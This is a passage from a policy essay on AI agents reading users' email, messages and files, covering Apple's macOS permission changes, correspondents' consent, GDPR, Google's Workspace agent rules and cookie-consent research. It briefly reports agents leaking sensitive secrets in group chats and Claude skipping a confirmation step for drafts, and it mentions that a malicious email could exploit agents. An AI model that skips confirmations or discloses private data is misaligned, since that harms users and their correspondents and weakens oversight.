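*Gemini Could Be Poking Through Your Emails* (Hively, 2026) describes privacy concerns about connecting Gmail to Google Search, although Google says Gemini doesn't learn directly from people's inboxes. A user can believe Google and still not want an assistant reading their email. Google also sets the rules for outside agents that connect to Gmail, so its choices affect those agents as well as Gemini.

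### Apple's new permissions on the Mac

On an iPhone, no app can read another app's data by default. Macs are more open. Since macOS 10.15, Apple has required apps to get the user's consent before reaching protected files, but a setting called Full Disk Access gives an app access to nearly everything at once. Apple provided it for programs such as backup software, and AI agents now request it too.

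Nellis (2026), in *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*, reports that on 2 October Apple promised new controls that would let people grant this access only through "very explicit user action". The announcement followed Jason Aten's complaint about Muse. Meta replied to the complaint by saying that access to messages was strictly opt-in and that users could revoke it at any time.

What happened on Aten's Mac is still unclear. Aten says he declined to connect Messages and later found it enabled in Muse's settings (Heer, 2026, *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*). Heer finds Aten's description confusing and cites Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

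Even if Meta is right, "opt-in" means only that the user did something. Once a person grants Full Disk Access, the Mac no longer keeps the agent out of their messages. The remaining barrier is Muse's own Messages connector, which Meta controls. A person who turned on Full Disk Access to let Muse tidy a folder would be relying on Meta's software not to access their messages.

Apple has responded with new screens in macOS 27.3, which was still a test version in early December 2026 (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). When someone adds an app, the default button is "Choose Folders". To grant everything, they must click "Bypass System Protections", then a red "OK" for each type of data, then another button, then enter a password and confirm. Apple is steering users here too, but towards giving an app less access.

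A related permission lets one app control others. In *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, Hackett (2026) quotes a report that users will be able to give an app access to Mail but not Messages. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that users can also make apps ask each time. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another, and some early testers already want to hide it. One called it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved, such as those that arrange windows.

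The third test version gives people more information when an app requests access to their Mail or Messages folder. *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026) reports that a window shows how many items the folder holds and how old the oldest are. The window also includes a warning that the app could read, change, delete and export them, and that it will have access to future messages too. People can then see how much they are sharing, which the phrase "access to Mail" doesn't tell them. They still don't learn how likely harm is, so much of the structural uncertainty remains.

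The new design suits uncertain users best, because it makes narrow access the easy choice. The extra clicks may also delay impatient users by a minute or so. But Tsai points out that the design has no read-only option, so an agent that only needs to search messages can also change them. An app also can't tell the Mac which folders it needs, so it has to explain this to the user. Apple advises users who are unsure what to choose to contact the app's developer, who may well want more access than the task requires.

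The biggest gap is that Apple is leaving all existing permissions in force. Someone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September under the old, vaguer screen will keep sharing everything unless they change the setting. In the example of the 1,000 users, 70% never would. Apple could show these people the new window once and let the old permission lapse if they didn't confirm it, though this would interrupt some backups and annoy people who had already made up their minds.

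### What strict defaults cost

An agent that starts with no access can't do much on its first day. Someone who wants help planning a trip might have to approve access to the mailbox, the calendar and the files separately before getting any help, and some people will give up halfway. In the example, they are among the 210 who go without something they wanted. An assessment that leaves out this loss will overrate the default.

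The loss also falls unevenly if the company that runs the device has its own agent. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, has some sympathy with the complaint that Siri, Apple's assistant, can reach about as much as an app with Full Disk Access but doesn't have to go through the same screens. Heer adds that on the current version of macOS, users who want to keep out Siri or Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, must exclude apps one by one. Siri's access is therefore on by default, while a rival has to persuade people to click through a row of red buttons.

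Heer doubts that protecting Siri is Apple's motive, and Viticci thinks the new controls could even help rivals. People who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with a whole Mac might let those companies' agents into one folder, if the companies support the narrower permissions. That seems plausible for a folder of invoices, but access to one folder is less useful to an agent that has to find things across mail, messages and files, which Siri can do from the start.

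Apple can argue that Siri adds less risk than a newcomer's assistant would, because customers already trust Apple with their data. That is a fair point about who holds the data, but it is weaker on what the assistant might do with it. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that encryption can't stop an assistant from misusing access it already has. Siri can read private data, take in text written by strangers and send information out. A malicious email could exploit any agent with those three abilities, whichever company makes it.

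The default should therefore depend on what an agent can read and do. A company's record can justify adjusting that default, but not skipping the question. If Apple showed the same count of emails and the same "Choose Folders" button before Siri's first search, more people might turn off some of Siri's access. Users would then choose between assistants based on something other than the number of clicks.

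## Who else would have to agree?

Even a user who considers every setting carefully can agree only for herself. Her mailbox also holds her sister's test results, a client's prices and a neighbour's new address. Nobody asked for the consent of these correspondents, meaning the people whose messages or details are in her accounts. The company that hosts the mailbox may also insist on deciding which agents can access it.

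### What correspondents didn't agree to

An agent that reads an inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that", as Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips. In *Privacy Is Power*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues more generally that privacy is collective because one person's disclosures expose others. On that view, a user who connects her mailbox gives away information that is only partly hers.

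Dana McKay of RMIT University in Melbourne told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that senders "should have to consent" before a recipient's AI reads their private emails. She said some emails contain medical or commercial secrets, and sometimes people just want to write to a person. Meta says it doesn't train its AI on private messages with friends and family, but that assurance doesn't cover messages that someone in the chat shares with the AI, so any member of a group chat could release what the others wrote.

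The obvious reply is that people have always been free to show their letters to an assistant. Secretaries opened their employers' post for generations, and nobody thought the senders had to approve. James Patto, a Melbourne lawyer, told Information Age that someone who turns on AI summaries is likewise managing their own inbox. He compared the summaries to a spam filter, which scans every incoming message without the sender's consent. He thinks consent matters much more if a company uses the emails for another purpose, such as training its models.

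McKay's rule would also give every sender a veto. Someone harassed by a former partner couldn't have an agent move the partner's messages into a separate folder unless the partner agreed. A user with 800 correspondents would need all of them to agree before an agent could search her whole mailbox, and by asking, she would reveal to them that she uses an agent.

### Is an agent like a secretary?

The comparison with a secretary works well for a single task. If an agent finds the dentist's last message and drafts a reply, the dentist is no worse off than if a secretary had done it.

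It works less well for a whole mailbox. A secretary who spent 30 seconds on each of 20,000 old emails would need about four working weeks, so hardly anyone would ask for that. The effort involved used to protect correspondents. A friend who mentioned a miscarriage in 2017 could rely on the message being buried under thousands of others. The user could search for it, but only if they remembered it existed and guessed the right word. An agent can find it while looking for something else, and may then include it in a message to a third person. In the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents with full access disclosed something sensitive in every chat. Those were the users' own secrets, and there is little reason to expect agents to be more careful with a friend's.

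Where the friend's email is stored depends on which company runs the agent. Google already holds every message in a Gmail account, so a summary by Google's own AI needn't put the friend's email on another company's computers. An outside agent may create a second copy under a second company's rules, and the friend has no way to find out about it. Patto's comparison to a spam filter therefore fits Google's own AI well but fits an outside agent with a long memory poorly. Abhinav Dhall of Monash University told Information Age that AI systems can extract details from a message and in some cases store patterns, which a human reader wouldn't normally do.

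The biggest difference is that a secretary works for one employer, while one company may run agents for millions of people. Suppose a man refuses to use any agent and exchanges emails with 50 people. If one person in 50 has connected a mailbox to the same company's agent, and his contacts are typical, there is a 64% chance that the company can read at least one of his conversations. If one person in ten has connected a mailbox, the chance is above 99%, and the company can read his conversations with about five of the 50. It could learn his address from one, his illness from another and his job search from a third, without asking him for anything.

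Each company decides whether to combine what it reads in different inboxes. Meta says that what Muse learns stays secure for each user, and nothing in the mishaps involving Muse or Grok Bot suggests that either company linked strangers' mailboxes. But the man with 50 contacts can't check whether a company has done this, and he can't withdraw permission because he never gave it.

The reply about letters is therefore a good defence of a user who gets help with her own post, but a much weaker defence of a company that keeps the letters or compares them with other people's. Requiring every correspondent's consent would punish the user for what the company might do, so limits on the company make more sense.

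### Who answers for correspondents under European law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". Its introductory text gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. This exemption probably covers a woman who has an agent sort emails from her family, so she wouldn't need a legal basis for handling her sister's data or have to tell her sister about it.

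The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled that a Swedish church volunteer wasn't covered when she posted details about her colleagues, including one colleague's foot injury, on a public web page. In 2014 it ruled the same way on a home security camera that also filmed the street. The exemption doesn't cover work either, so the illustrator who has an agent email invoices to her accountant is responsible for what happens to her clients' data.

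The exemption doesn't cover the company behind the agent. According to the same introductory text, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for personal activities. What the company owes correspondents depends on its role. A "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, while a "processor" handles data on another's instructions. A company that searches a mailbox because the user asked looks like a processor. If it keeps the emails to train a model, it becomes a controller because it is using them for its own purpose.

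If the user is exempt and the company is only her processor, nobody clearly has a controller's duties towards her sister, such as telling the sister what is happening to her data. A regulator could fix this by treating the company as a controller anyway, on the grounds that it designed the agent and chose what the agent's memory retains.

As a controller, the company would need a legal basis for using the sister's data, separate from any basis it has for the user's own. It can't easily ask for the sister's consent, because it has no relationship with her. It can't rely on its contract with the user either, because that basis covers only the data of people who are party to the contract or about to be. That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires the company to show that it or someone else, such as the user, has a genuine interest, that the interest requires this use of the data, and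 that the sister's interests don't outweigh it.

Searching last month's emails for a dentist's message should be easy to justify as necessary, but indexing 12 years of family correspondence in case it proves useful is much harder to justify. The balance also depends on what people can reasonably expect. Patto, speaking about Australian law, predicts that AI features will become normal in email and that reasonable expectations will change with them. The justification could then become circular, with companies defending their reading of correspondents' messages partly on the grounds that they have done it for years.

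Health details are a bigger obstacle. The GDPR bans the use of health data with only a few exceptions, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. The main exception that could fit is explicit consent from the person the data is about. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice said that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Almost any mailbox contains a sensitive item, so a strict reading would make it very difficult for a company to use whole mailboxes for its own purposes. This gives the company a strong reason to remain a processor and do only what users ask.

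Correspondents have some rights against a controller, including a right to object when it relies on legitimate interests. A controller that got their data from somebody else must normally inform them, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company whose users' mailboxes contain millions of strangers' names would surely claim that exception, and correspondents who aren't told that the company has their data can't object to its use.

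### Google's new rule for Workspace

A mailbox host can set conditions that neither the user nor the correspondents chose. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (24 November 2026) announces two official routes for agents, open to all customers of Workspace, which includes Gmail, Drive, Docs and Calendar. One is a set of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. The other is a command-line tool for agents that run on a developer's own machine.

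From 1 February 2027, outside agents will have to use one of these routes instead of the interfaces that ordinary programs use, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail*. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, quotes the clause in the new developer terms, which covers any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent". Developers may not disguise an agent. Google will limit agents that keep using the old interfaces to the lowest usage tier, and can cut them off for breaching the terms. A nightly backup program without AI can keep using the old interfaces, but a hobbyist's script that feeds an inbox to a language model may well count as an agent.

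Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter article, that Google says its servers require the user's confirmation before an agent sends email, changes who can see a Drive file or makes bulk edits. This helps most if Google's server holds the email until the user confirms. If the agent's own software handles confirmation, the agent may skip that step, as Claude did with drafts. Frequent confirmations could also cause approval fatigue, and a strict rule would prevent users from granting a narrow standing permission, such as sending invoices to one accountant.

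The new terms do more for correspondents than any permission prompt could, and the sister doesn't have to do anything to benefit. As Smith describes them, developers may process Workspace data only for active tasks that the user authorised, must delete it when the user disconnects, and may not train models on it. Google may also limit how long they keep memory indexes and profiles built from the data to 30 days. Google also says its servers can return summaries instead of raw data, mainly to save money and time. This might keep some of the sister's messages off another company's computers, but the Gmail server also lets agents read whole threads.

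### The developers' objections

The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash against the rule among business customers and developers. Peter Liu, whose company Compound makes agents for financial services, has to rebuild the connector that brings in his customers' calendars. He believes Google wants everyone on its servers so that it can restrict what agents do. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz builds its own agents to forward travel receipts and create documents, and its Guido Appenzeller said the firm might have to leave Gmail. Joshua McKenty, who runs a security company, uses one outside agent to sort his Gmail and another to draft his replies. He fears that Google's own agents will end up with privileges that no others get.

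His fear is reasonable, because Google competes with the agents it is regulating. It introduced a Gemini agent for businesses on 8 October (Kurian, 2026, *Gemini at Work 2026*). Google says the same rules apply to its own agents.

There was already one sign that Google treated outsiders unequally. On 26 November, Smith found that the public Gmail server could draft messages but not send them. Google reserved sending for partners without saying who qualified, while Anthropic's connector was already advertised as able to send. A day later, Kowalski (2026), in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations*, reported that Google's documentation now included sending, replying and forwarding. This change removes much of the complaint about unequal treatment, but it also shows how quickly Google can widen or narrow what a user may delegate.

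From 1 April 2027, Google will also charge large developers between $0.10 and $0.50 per 1,000 requests, while smaller ones can make 5,000 requests a day for free. An agent that checks a mailbox every fifteen minutes makes at least 96 requests a day, so a developer would exceed the free limit with its 53rd user. After that, each user would cost between about $3.50 and $17.50 a year before discounts. Google says that over 99% of active developers stay below the free limit, but the few above it probably serve most of the people who use agents.

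Some of Google's terms protect people, some protect Google, and several do both.

| Term | What users and correspondents gain | What Google gains |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before sending, sharing or bulk edits | A chance to stop a mistake | Little, if its own agents must ask too |
| Possible 30-day limit on indexes and profiles | Fewer lasting records of their messages | Rivals must rebuild their memory, while Google still holds the mailbox |
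| No training on Workspace data | Their emails stay out of other companies' models | Rivals can't learn from the data |
| Charges for heavy use | Perhaps less needless reading | Income, and higher costs for rivals |
| No use of the data to build a competing Workspace product | Almost nothing | Protection from competition |

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has argued in court that a customer's permission isn't enough to let an agent use its store. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and sued in November 2025. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

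An earlier American case favours Amazon. Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, accessed Facebook with its users' permission and kept doing so after Facebook told it to stop. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had objected. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in, even though the friend lent the key.

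In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco reached a similar view of Comet, finding that it probably had the customers' permission but lacked Amazon's. The judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, but an appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither ruling decided the case.

Amazon blocked Muse in September, while Shopify let it in. By the end of November, Amazon and Meta were in talks. Parekh sees such barriers mainly as opening positions in a negotiation over who gets paid. If he is right, the companies are bargaining partly over the user's permission, without the user taking part.

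### Protection or a competitor's veto?

The bank in the court's example has a reasonable case, because it has other customers to protect. Thota and Calder (2026), in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, describe Google's change as a security measure and say Workspace has 4 billion users and 13 million organisations. At that size, one careless agent could expose many people who never chose to use it. Google can also see misuse across many accounts that a single user would miss.

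But a company that let in only its own agents would be protecting something other than its users. A shopper whose agent can't enter Amazon can buy the same keyboard from another shop. Leaving Gmail is much harder for someone whose bank, doctor and friends all have the address. A mail host has a better reason than a shop to control agents, because it holds correspondents' secrets, but it also has more power to abuse that control.

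A rule is easier to trust if it targets what an agent does and binds the host's own agent equally. A rule requiring confirmation before sending can meet that standard, but a ban on competing products can't. Charges are doubtful even if Google applies them to itself, because the money stays within the company.

It also matters whom a rule protects. A user should be able to waive a safeguard that exists mainly for her own sake. If she wants her agent to send invoices to her accountant without asking, Google has little reason to stop her. She has a much weaker claim to waive a rule requiring the agent to delete her sister's test results, because her sister would bear the harm.

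## What does the law require of consent, and does it work?

A user can waive a safeguard only if her consent is valid, and European law sets conditions for validity. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must be able to prove that it obtained consent. The UK kept the same test after leaving the EU. American law mostly requires companies to describe what they do with data and to keep to that description.

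### When "Allow" isn't legal consent

Under the GDPR, a company doesn't always need consent for its AI agent to read a user's mailbox. Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data, and another is a contract with the person the data is about. If a user asks the agent to find her dentist's last message, it has to search her email, so the company can rely on its contract with her.

In its 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can rely on its contract with a user to justify using their data only if that use is objectively indispensable to something essential to the contract. Searching for the dentist's message passes that test, but training a future model on her email doesn't, because the agent could find the message without that training. Earlier that year, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead regulator for many large technology companies,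 fined Meta €390 million after Meta had treated personalised advertising as part of its contract with users.

Clicking "Allow" therefore gives the connector its digital key and may also record the user's consent in the legal sense. If the company relies on the contract rather than consent, a vaguely worded button doesn't make reading the user's data illegal, but the company may use only the data the task requires.

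A contract isn't enough for data about health, religion, politics, trade union membership or sex life. The company will usually need explicit consent, which means a clear statement, such as ticking a box beside a sentence that mentions health data. It can't tell which emails are sensitive until its software has read them, so in practice it has to ask in advance for consent to cover the whole mailbox.

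| Use of the user's email | Basis the company would probably choose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a message she asked for | Contract | Searching more than the task needs |
| Building a lasting memory of her life | Contract or consent | The service may not need all of it |
| Summarising her test results | Explicit consent | The screen may not have mentioned health |
| Choosing advertisements | Consent | She may have agreed only to get better answers |
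| Training a model | Legitimate interests or consent | Her correspondents haven't agreed |

### A full mailbox, test by test

Suppose a woman in Lyon connects a new agent to her mailbox, which goes back 12 years. She sees a screen listing the agent's permissions to read, write, send and permanently delete her email, and she presses "Allow". In a privacy policy linked from the screen, the company says it uses email to provide, personalise and improve its services. The company relies on this one click as her consent to everything in the policy.

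A user's consent is freely given if she can refuse without losing anything that doesn't depend on access to her mailbox. An agent can't sort an inbox it can't read, so losing that feature doesn't penalize her for refusing. The company would penalize her if it refused to sort her inbox unless she also let it train AI on her messages. European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so an employer that wants staff to connect their mailboxes will usually need a legal basis other than consent.

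An account grant is most likely to fail the requirement that consent be specific. The GDPR ties consent to purposes, but an account grant lists powers. The user can see that the agent can send email, but not what for. Finding messages, building a memory and training a model are different purposes, and the company should ask for consent to each separately. Even separate questions may not be enough, since "acting as your assistant" could describe almost any use of a mailbox. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen argues that agents with open-ended goals pose fundamental challenges to laws that assume consent and fixed purposes. This is harder to dispute for a general assistant than for an agent that only sorts incoming mail into folders, because a company can state that purpose and a user can judge it.

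For her consent to be informed, the company has to tell her in plain language at least who will use her data and why. European regulators have long considered phrases like "improving users' experience" too vague, so this policy would probably fail. But a company with a clear policy doesn't have to check that she read it, so the law can count her as informed when she knows almost nothing about what she agreed to.

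A user who presses "Allow" unambiguously agrees to at least give the agent access, but leaving a default setting unchanged isn't unambiguous agreement. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't produce valid consent. When OpenAI launched an earlier agent, Privacy International noted that training was on by default for ordinary users and argued that it should be opt-in. A company that trains by default can't rely on consent, so it will usually rely on legitimate interests, which gives users a right to object afterwards.

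Google's treatment of Gmail shows several of these problems at once. Security.NL's *Google komt met uitzondering om Gmail-data voor advertenties te gebruiken* (2026) relays reports of a new exception in Google's privacy policy. Google still promises not to use the contents of Gmail to personalise ads, except for people who let other Google services that show personalised ads use their Gmail data. People give that permission when they turn on Personal Intelligence, which gives Gemini and Google Search access to Gmail. Google says that the feature is opt-in, that ads won't draw directly on the inbox and that it won't use sensitive information to target people. Ars Technica objects that Google promotes the feature with pop-ups that don't explain the consequences. Someone who connected Gmail in the spring to get better answers did choose to connect it, but she was hardly deciding about advertising.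 If Google relied on consent under the GDPR, it would have to ask her separately about using her Gmail data for ads.

The woman in Lyon can probably disconnect her mailbox in a few clicks, which meets the legal requirement if the switch is about as easy to find as the "Allow" button was. If consent was the company's only legal basis for using her data, it must also delete the data when she withdraws consent and asks for deletion. It is difficult to check that the company has done so. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's advisory council on AI, gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent. The agent may have copied the contents into several memories, and the user can't easily find out whether any copies remain.

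Even when consent is valid, Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by default, so the company's initial settings must limit the agent to the data that each purpose needs. The limit applies to how much data the agent collects, how long it is kept and who can see it. An agent that only has to move an appointment should therefore start with recent messages. But the limit depends on how the company defines the purpose. A company that defines it as anticipating everything the user might want can argue that the agent needs the whole mailbox.

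### What regulators have said about agents

The firmest statement came from the Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 4 December 2026. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train AI models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages, but committed not to after talks with the DPC. The DPC regards such training as a serious intrusion on users and non-users, and as a breach of the GDPR. It also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on sensitive data, though talks on that subject continue.

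These commitments matter, but they aren't a binding decision. If a company broke one, the DPC would still have to open a case and prove that the company had breached the GDPR. The DPC named no companies, so users can't tell from the statement whether their agent's maker is among them. The statement also covers only training, so an agent could read 12 years of email and keep a private profile of its user without breaking any of the commitments. More commitments may follow, because the DPC expects more cases involving agents, Woollacott (2026) reported in September in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

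In January 2026 the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, published a report listing risks it saw in agents, including overly broad purposes, the use of more data than a task needs, and unintended inferences about sensitive matters. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO said the report was not intended as guidance. In February Spain's authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), 71 pages of guidance for organisations that use agents to handle personal data. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI* describes how the guidance relates GDPR duties to features of agents such as memory and planning. The AEPD did not aim to judge any particular use of agents.

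CIANum, an advisory body, suggested in July that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, should write recommendations specifically for agents. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. CIANum reads a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice as requiring a person to have real influence on such a decision, so a purely formal sign-off isn't enough. Most email tasks aren't that serious, but for those that are, such as accepting a job offer, a user who approves permission prompts by reflex may not count as having made the decision.

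The closest binding decision on consent in a mailbox concerns advertising, not agents. In September 2025 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €325 million, partly for showing advertisements among the emails in Gmail inboxes without consent, and ordered it to change its practices. The CNIL closed that order on 23 September 2026, presumably because Google had complied.

### The EU's proposed changes

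The EU may change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission admitted that the current approach to cookies had led to "consent fatigue and the proliferation of cookie banners", as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, people would answer with one click and save their preferences in their browser. Under the plan, websites would have to obey the browser's signal.

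PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that the Council, which represents the EU's governments, removed the signal from its draft in June 2026 after intense lobbying by industry, with Google in a central role. The negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October would exempt six purposes from cookie consent and make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. A similar waiting period for agents would stop a company from asking for access to the same mailbox every week, but this one covers only cookies.

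Another clause matters more for agents. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI systems without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests. Companies often rely on this basis for training already, but the legality of doing so has been disputed. The word "operate" could extend it to an agent's routine reading of a user's mailbox, although the company would still have to show that the user's interests don't outweigh its own.

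None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can't begin before then.

### Notice and choice in the United States

American privacy law has traditionally relied on notice and choice. A company publishes a privacy policy, and anyone who then uses the service is treated as having chosen to accept it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which are claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC would have a strong case against a company that trained on email after promising not to, but a much weaker one if the company had disclosed the training in a policy that few users read. The notice may even give false reassurance, since Turow and colleagues found that many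 of the Americans they surveyed didn't know a website with a privacy policy may still share their data.

The FTC can also challenge unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company would argue that users could have avoided the harm by refusing access, but that wouldn't work if the company changed the terms after they granted it. FTC staff warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training on data already collected could be unfair or deceptive.

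California's privacy law goes further by classing the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages as sensitive, unless the business was the intended recipient. In many cases, people can tell a company to limit its use of this data to what an average customer would expect from the service. But this is an opt-out, which a resigned user is unlikely to use. When a company does need consent, California defines it almost the same way as the GDPR, and accepting broad terms of use doesn't count.

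California also doesn't count agreement obtained through dark patterns as consent, and its rules require that refusing be no harder than agreeing. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because the company's privacy tool required two steps to turn advertising cookies off and only one to turn them back on. A setup screen that put "Allow" at the front and the refusal three menus deep would raise the same problem. From 1 January 2027, just after the EU's governments rejected browser signals, California will require browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data.

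Amazon's case against Perplexity, the best-known American case on agents' access to accounts, won't do much to clarify these rules. The court has so far focused on whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers', not on whether the customers knew what they were agreeing to. App stores also have their own rules. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* reports that apps must now get explicit permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI, though it is unclear how Apple will enforce this.

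### How legal consent worked for cookies

Cookie banners are the largest test of these requirements. Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, and many help companies track people from site to site. EU law requires consent for cookies that a site doesn't strictly need, and since 2018 that consent has had to meet the GDPR's standard.

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the consent banners on a German website in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors interacted most with banners at the lower left of the screen, and highlighting the "accept" option strongly affected what they chose. The researchers concluded that if websites offered separate choices for each purpose with nothing selected in advance, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to cookies from outside companies. Many visitors ignore banners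 altogether, which counts as refusal when nothing is selected in advance but as consent when a website treats silence as agreement. The 0.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people object to the cookies.

Many websites didn't follow the law. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used the five most common consent tools. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: visitors had to act to consent, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no optional boxes were ticked in advance. In the paper's experiment with 40 people, moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the size of the first effect is hard to dismiss.

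Refusing cookies often made no difference. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, used software to operate the banners on 97,000 websites popular in the EU and compared people's options with the cookies the sites set. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected their data after a refusal. Digital resignation looks fairly accurate in these circumstances.

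Enforcement improved some cookie banners. At the end of 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google added a "reject all" button in Europe a few months later.

### From banners to mailboxes

Button placement probably affects consent to agents too, because their setup screens use the same kinds of buttons. The size of the effect may differ, because visitors rarely gain anything from a tracking cookie, while an agent with access to a mailbox can save its user hours. People setting up an agent therefore have more reason to think before they answer, and more to lose by refusing.

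Refusal is also easier to enforce for a connector than for a cookie, because the mail host can withhold the connector's key, while a website can ignore a refusal and set the cookie anyway. Switching off training or memory is more like refusing cookies, because the user has to trust the company to obey. Bouhoula and colleagues could at least detect when a website ignored a refusal by looking at the cookies on their own machines, but users can't check a company's training data that way.

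Most people connect a mailbox once but may see many permission prompts, so the prompts resemble cookie banners more than the initial grant of access does. If regulators required full GDPR consent for every email an agent opens, they would probably recreate the consent fatigue that the Commission now wants to reduce. GDPR's consent tests suit rarer decisions better, such as whether a company may keep a lasting profile or use the mailbox for advertising.

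Regulators should find agents easier to supervise than cookies in one respect, because a handful of companies run the most popular agents, while cookie banners appear on millions of websites. The DPC obtained its commitments on training within weeks, and they protect even users who never open a settings page. Checking whether the companies keep these commitments will take longer, because someone will have to look inside the companies' systems.

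## What rules could protect users without relying on consent?

A company that has promised the DPC not to train on private messages must keep that promise for every user, including those who click through the screens without reading them. Lawmakers could set more limits like this. The best choice of limits depends partly on why people grant access.

### What each explanation asks of a regulator

If the privacy calculus is right, people need good terms to choose between. A regulator would then make companies disclose what data they keep. It would also make it easy for users to move their settings and history to a rival agent (portability), so that companies with bad terms lose customers.

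Users who think every company will take their data anyway won't study a comparison of terms. Protecting them requires duties and limits that apply to companies no matter what users agree to.

Cooling-off periods could help with present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate benefits. Shoppers in the EU can usually return something they bought online within 14 days, and a similar right would let people cancel an agent they connected in a hurry. But the agent may have copied a whole mailbox by the first evening, and cancelling alone would not undo that. The period would have to run before access begins, or the company would have to delete everything it had kept.

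Under structural uncertainty, Cofone favours targeted transparency and a right to undo. Companies would have to explain what they may infer from the data, give concrete examples of its uses, say where the data goes next, and update people when any of this changes. A notice about an agent's access to a mailbox might warn that the agent can infer an illness from appointments and pharmacy receipts. Cofone accepts that constant updates could overwhelm users, so he suggests giving them a short summary and giving regulators and researchers the details. He sees the right to erase data as a way for users to revise a choice they made in ignorance. For an agent, erasure would have to cover the notes in its memory, including the conclusions in them, though it couldn't recall emails already sent.

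Each remedy can fail or do harm if the explanation behind it is wrong. Cofone warns against removing future choices when people expect to learn more. For example, a woman who has barred herself from connecting her mailbox for a year can't connect it even if an audit during that year reassures her. The reverse mistake is to give a present-biased user more facts and a right to undo, since she already knew the facts and will put off using the right. If a regulator mistakes resigned users for careful bargainers, companies can present those users' clicks as informed choices. The opposite error may lead it to ban a free AI agent that some users understood and wanted.

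Some rules help under all four explanations. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who connected their mailboxes, 500 thought it was worth it and 200 acted out of impatience. A day's delay could help those 200 but would hold up the other 800. A ban on using email for advertising would protect all 1,000 and their correspondents. It would hurt only those among the 500 who would gladly have let the company use their email in return for a cheaper agent.

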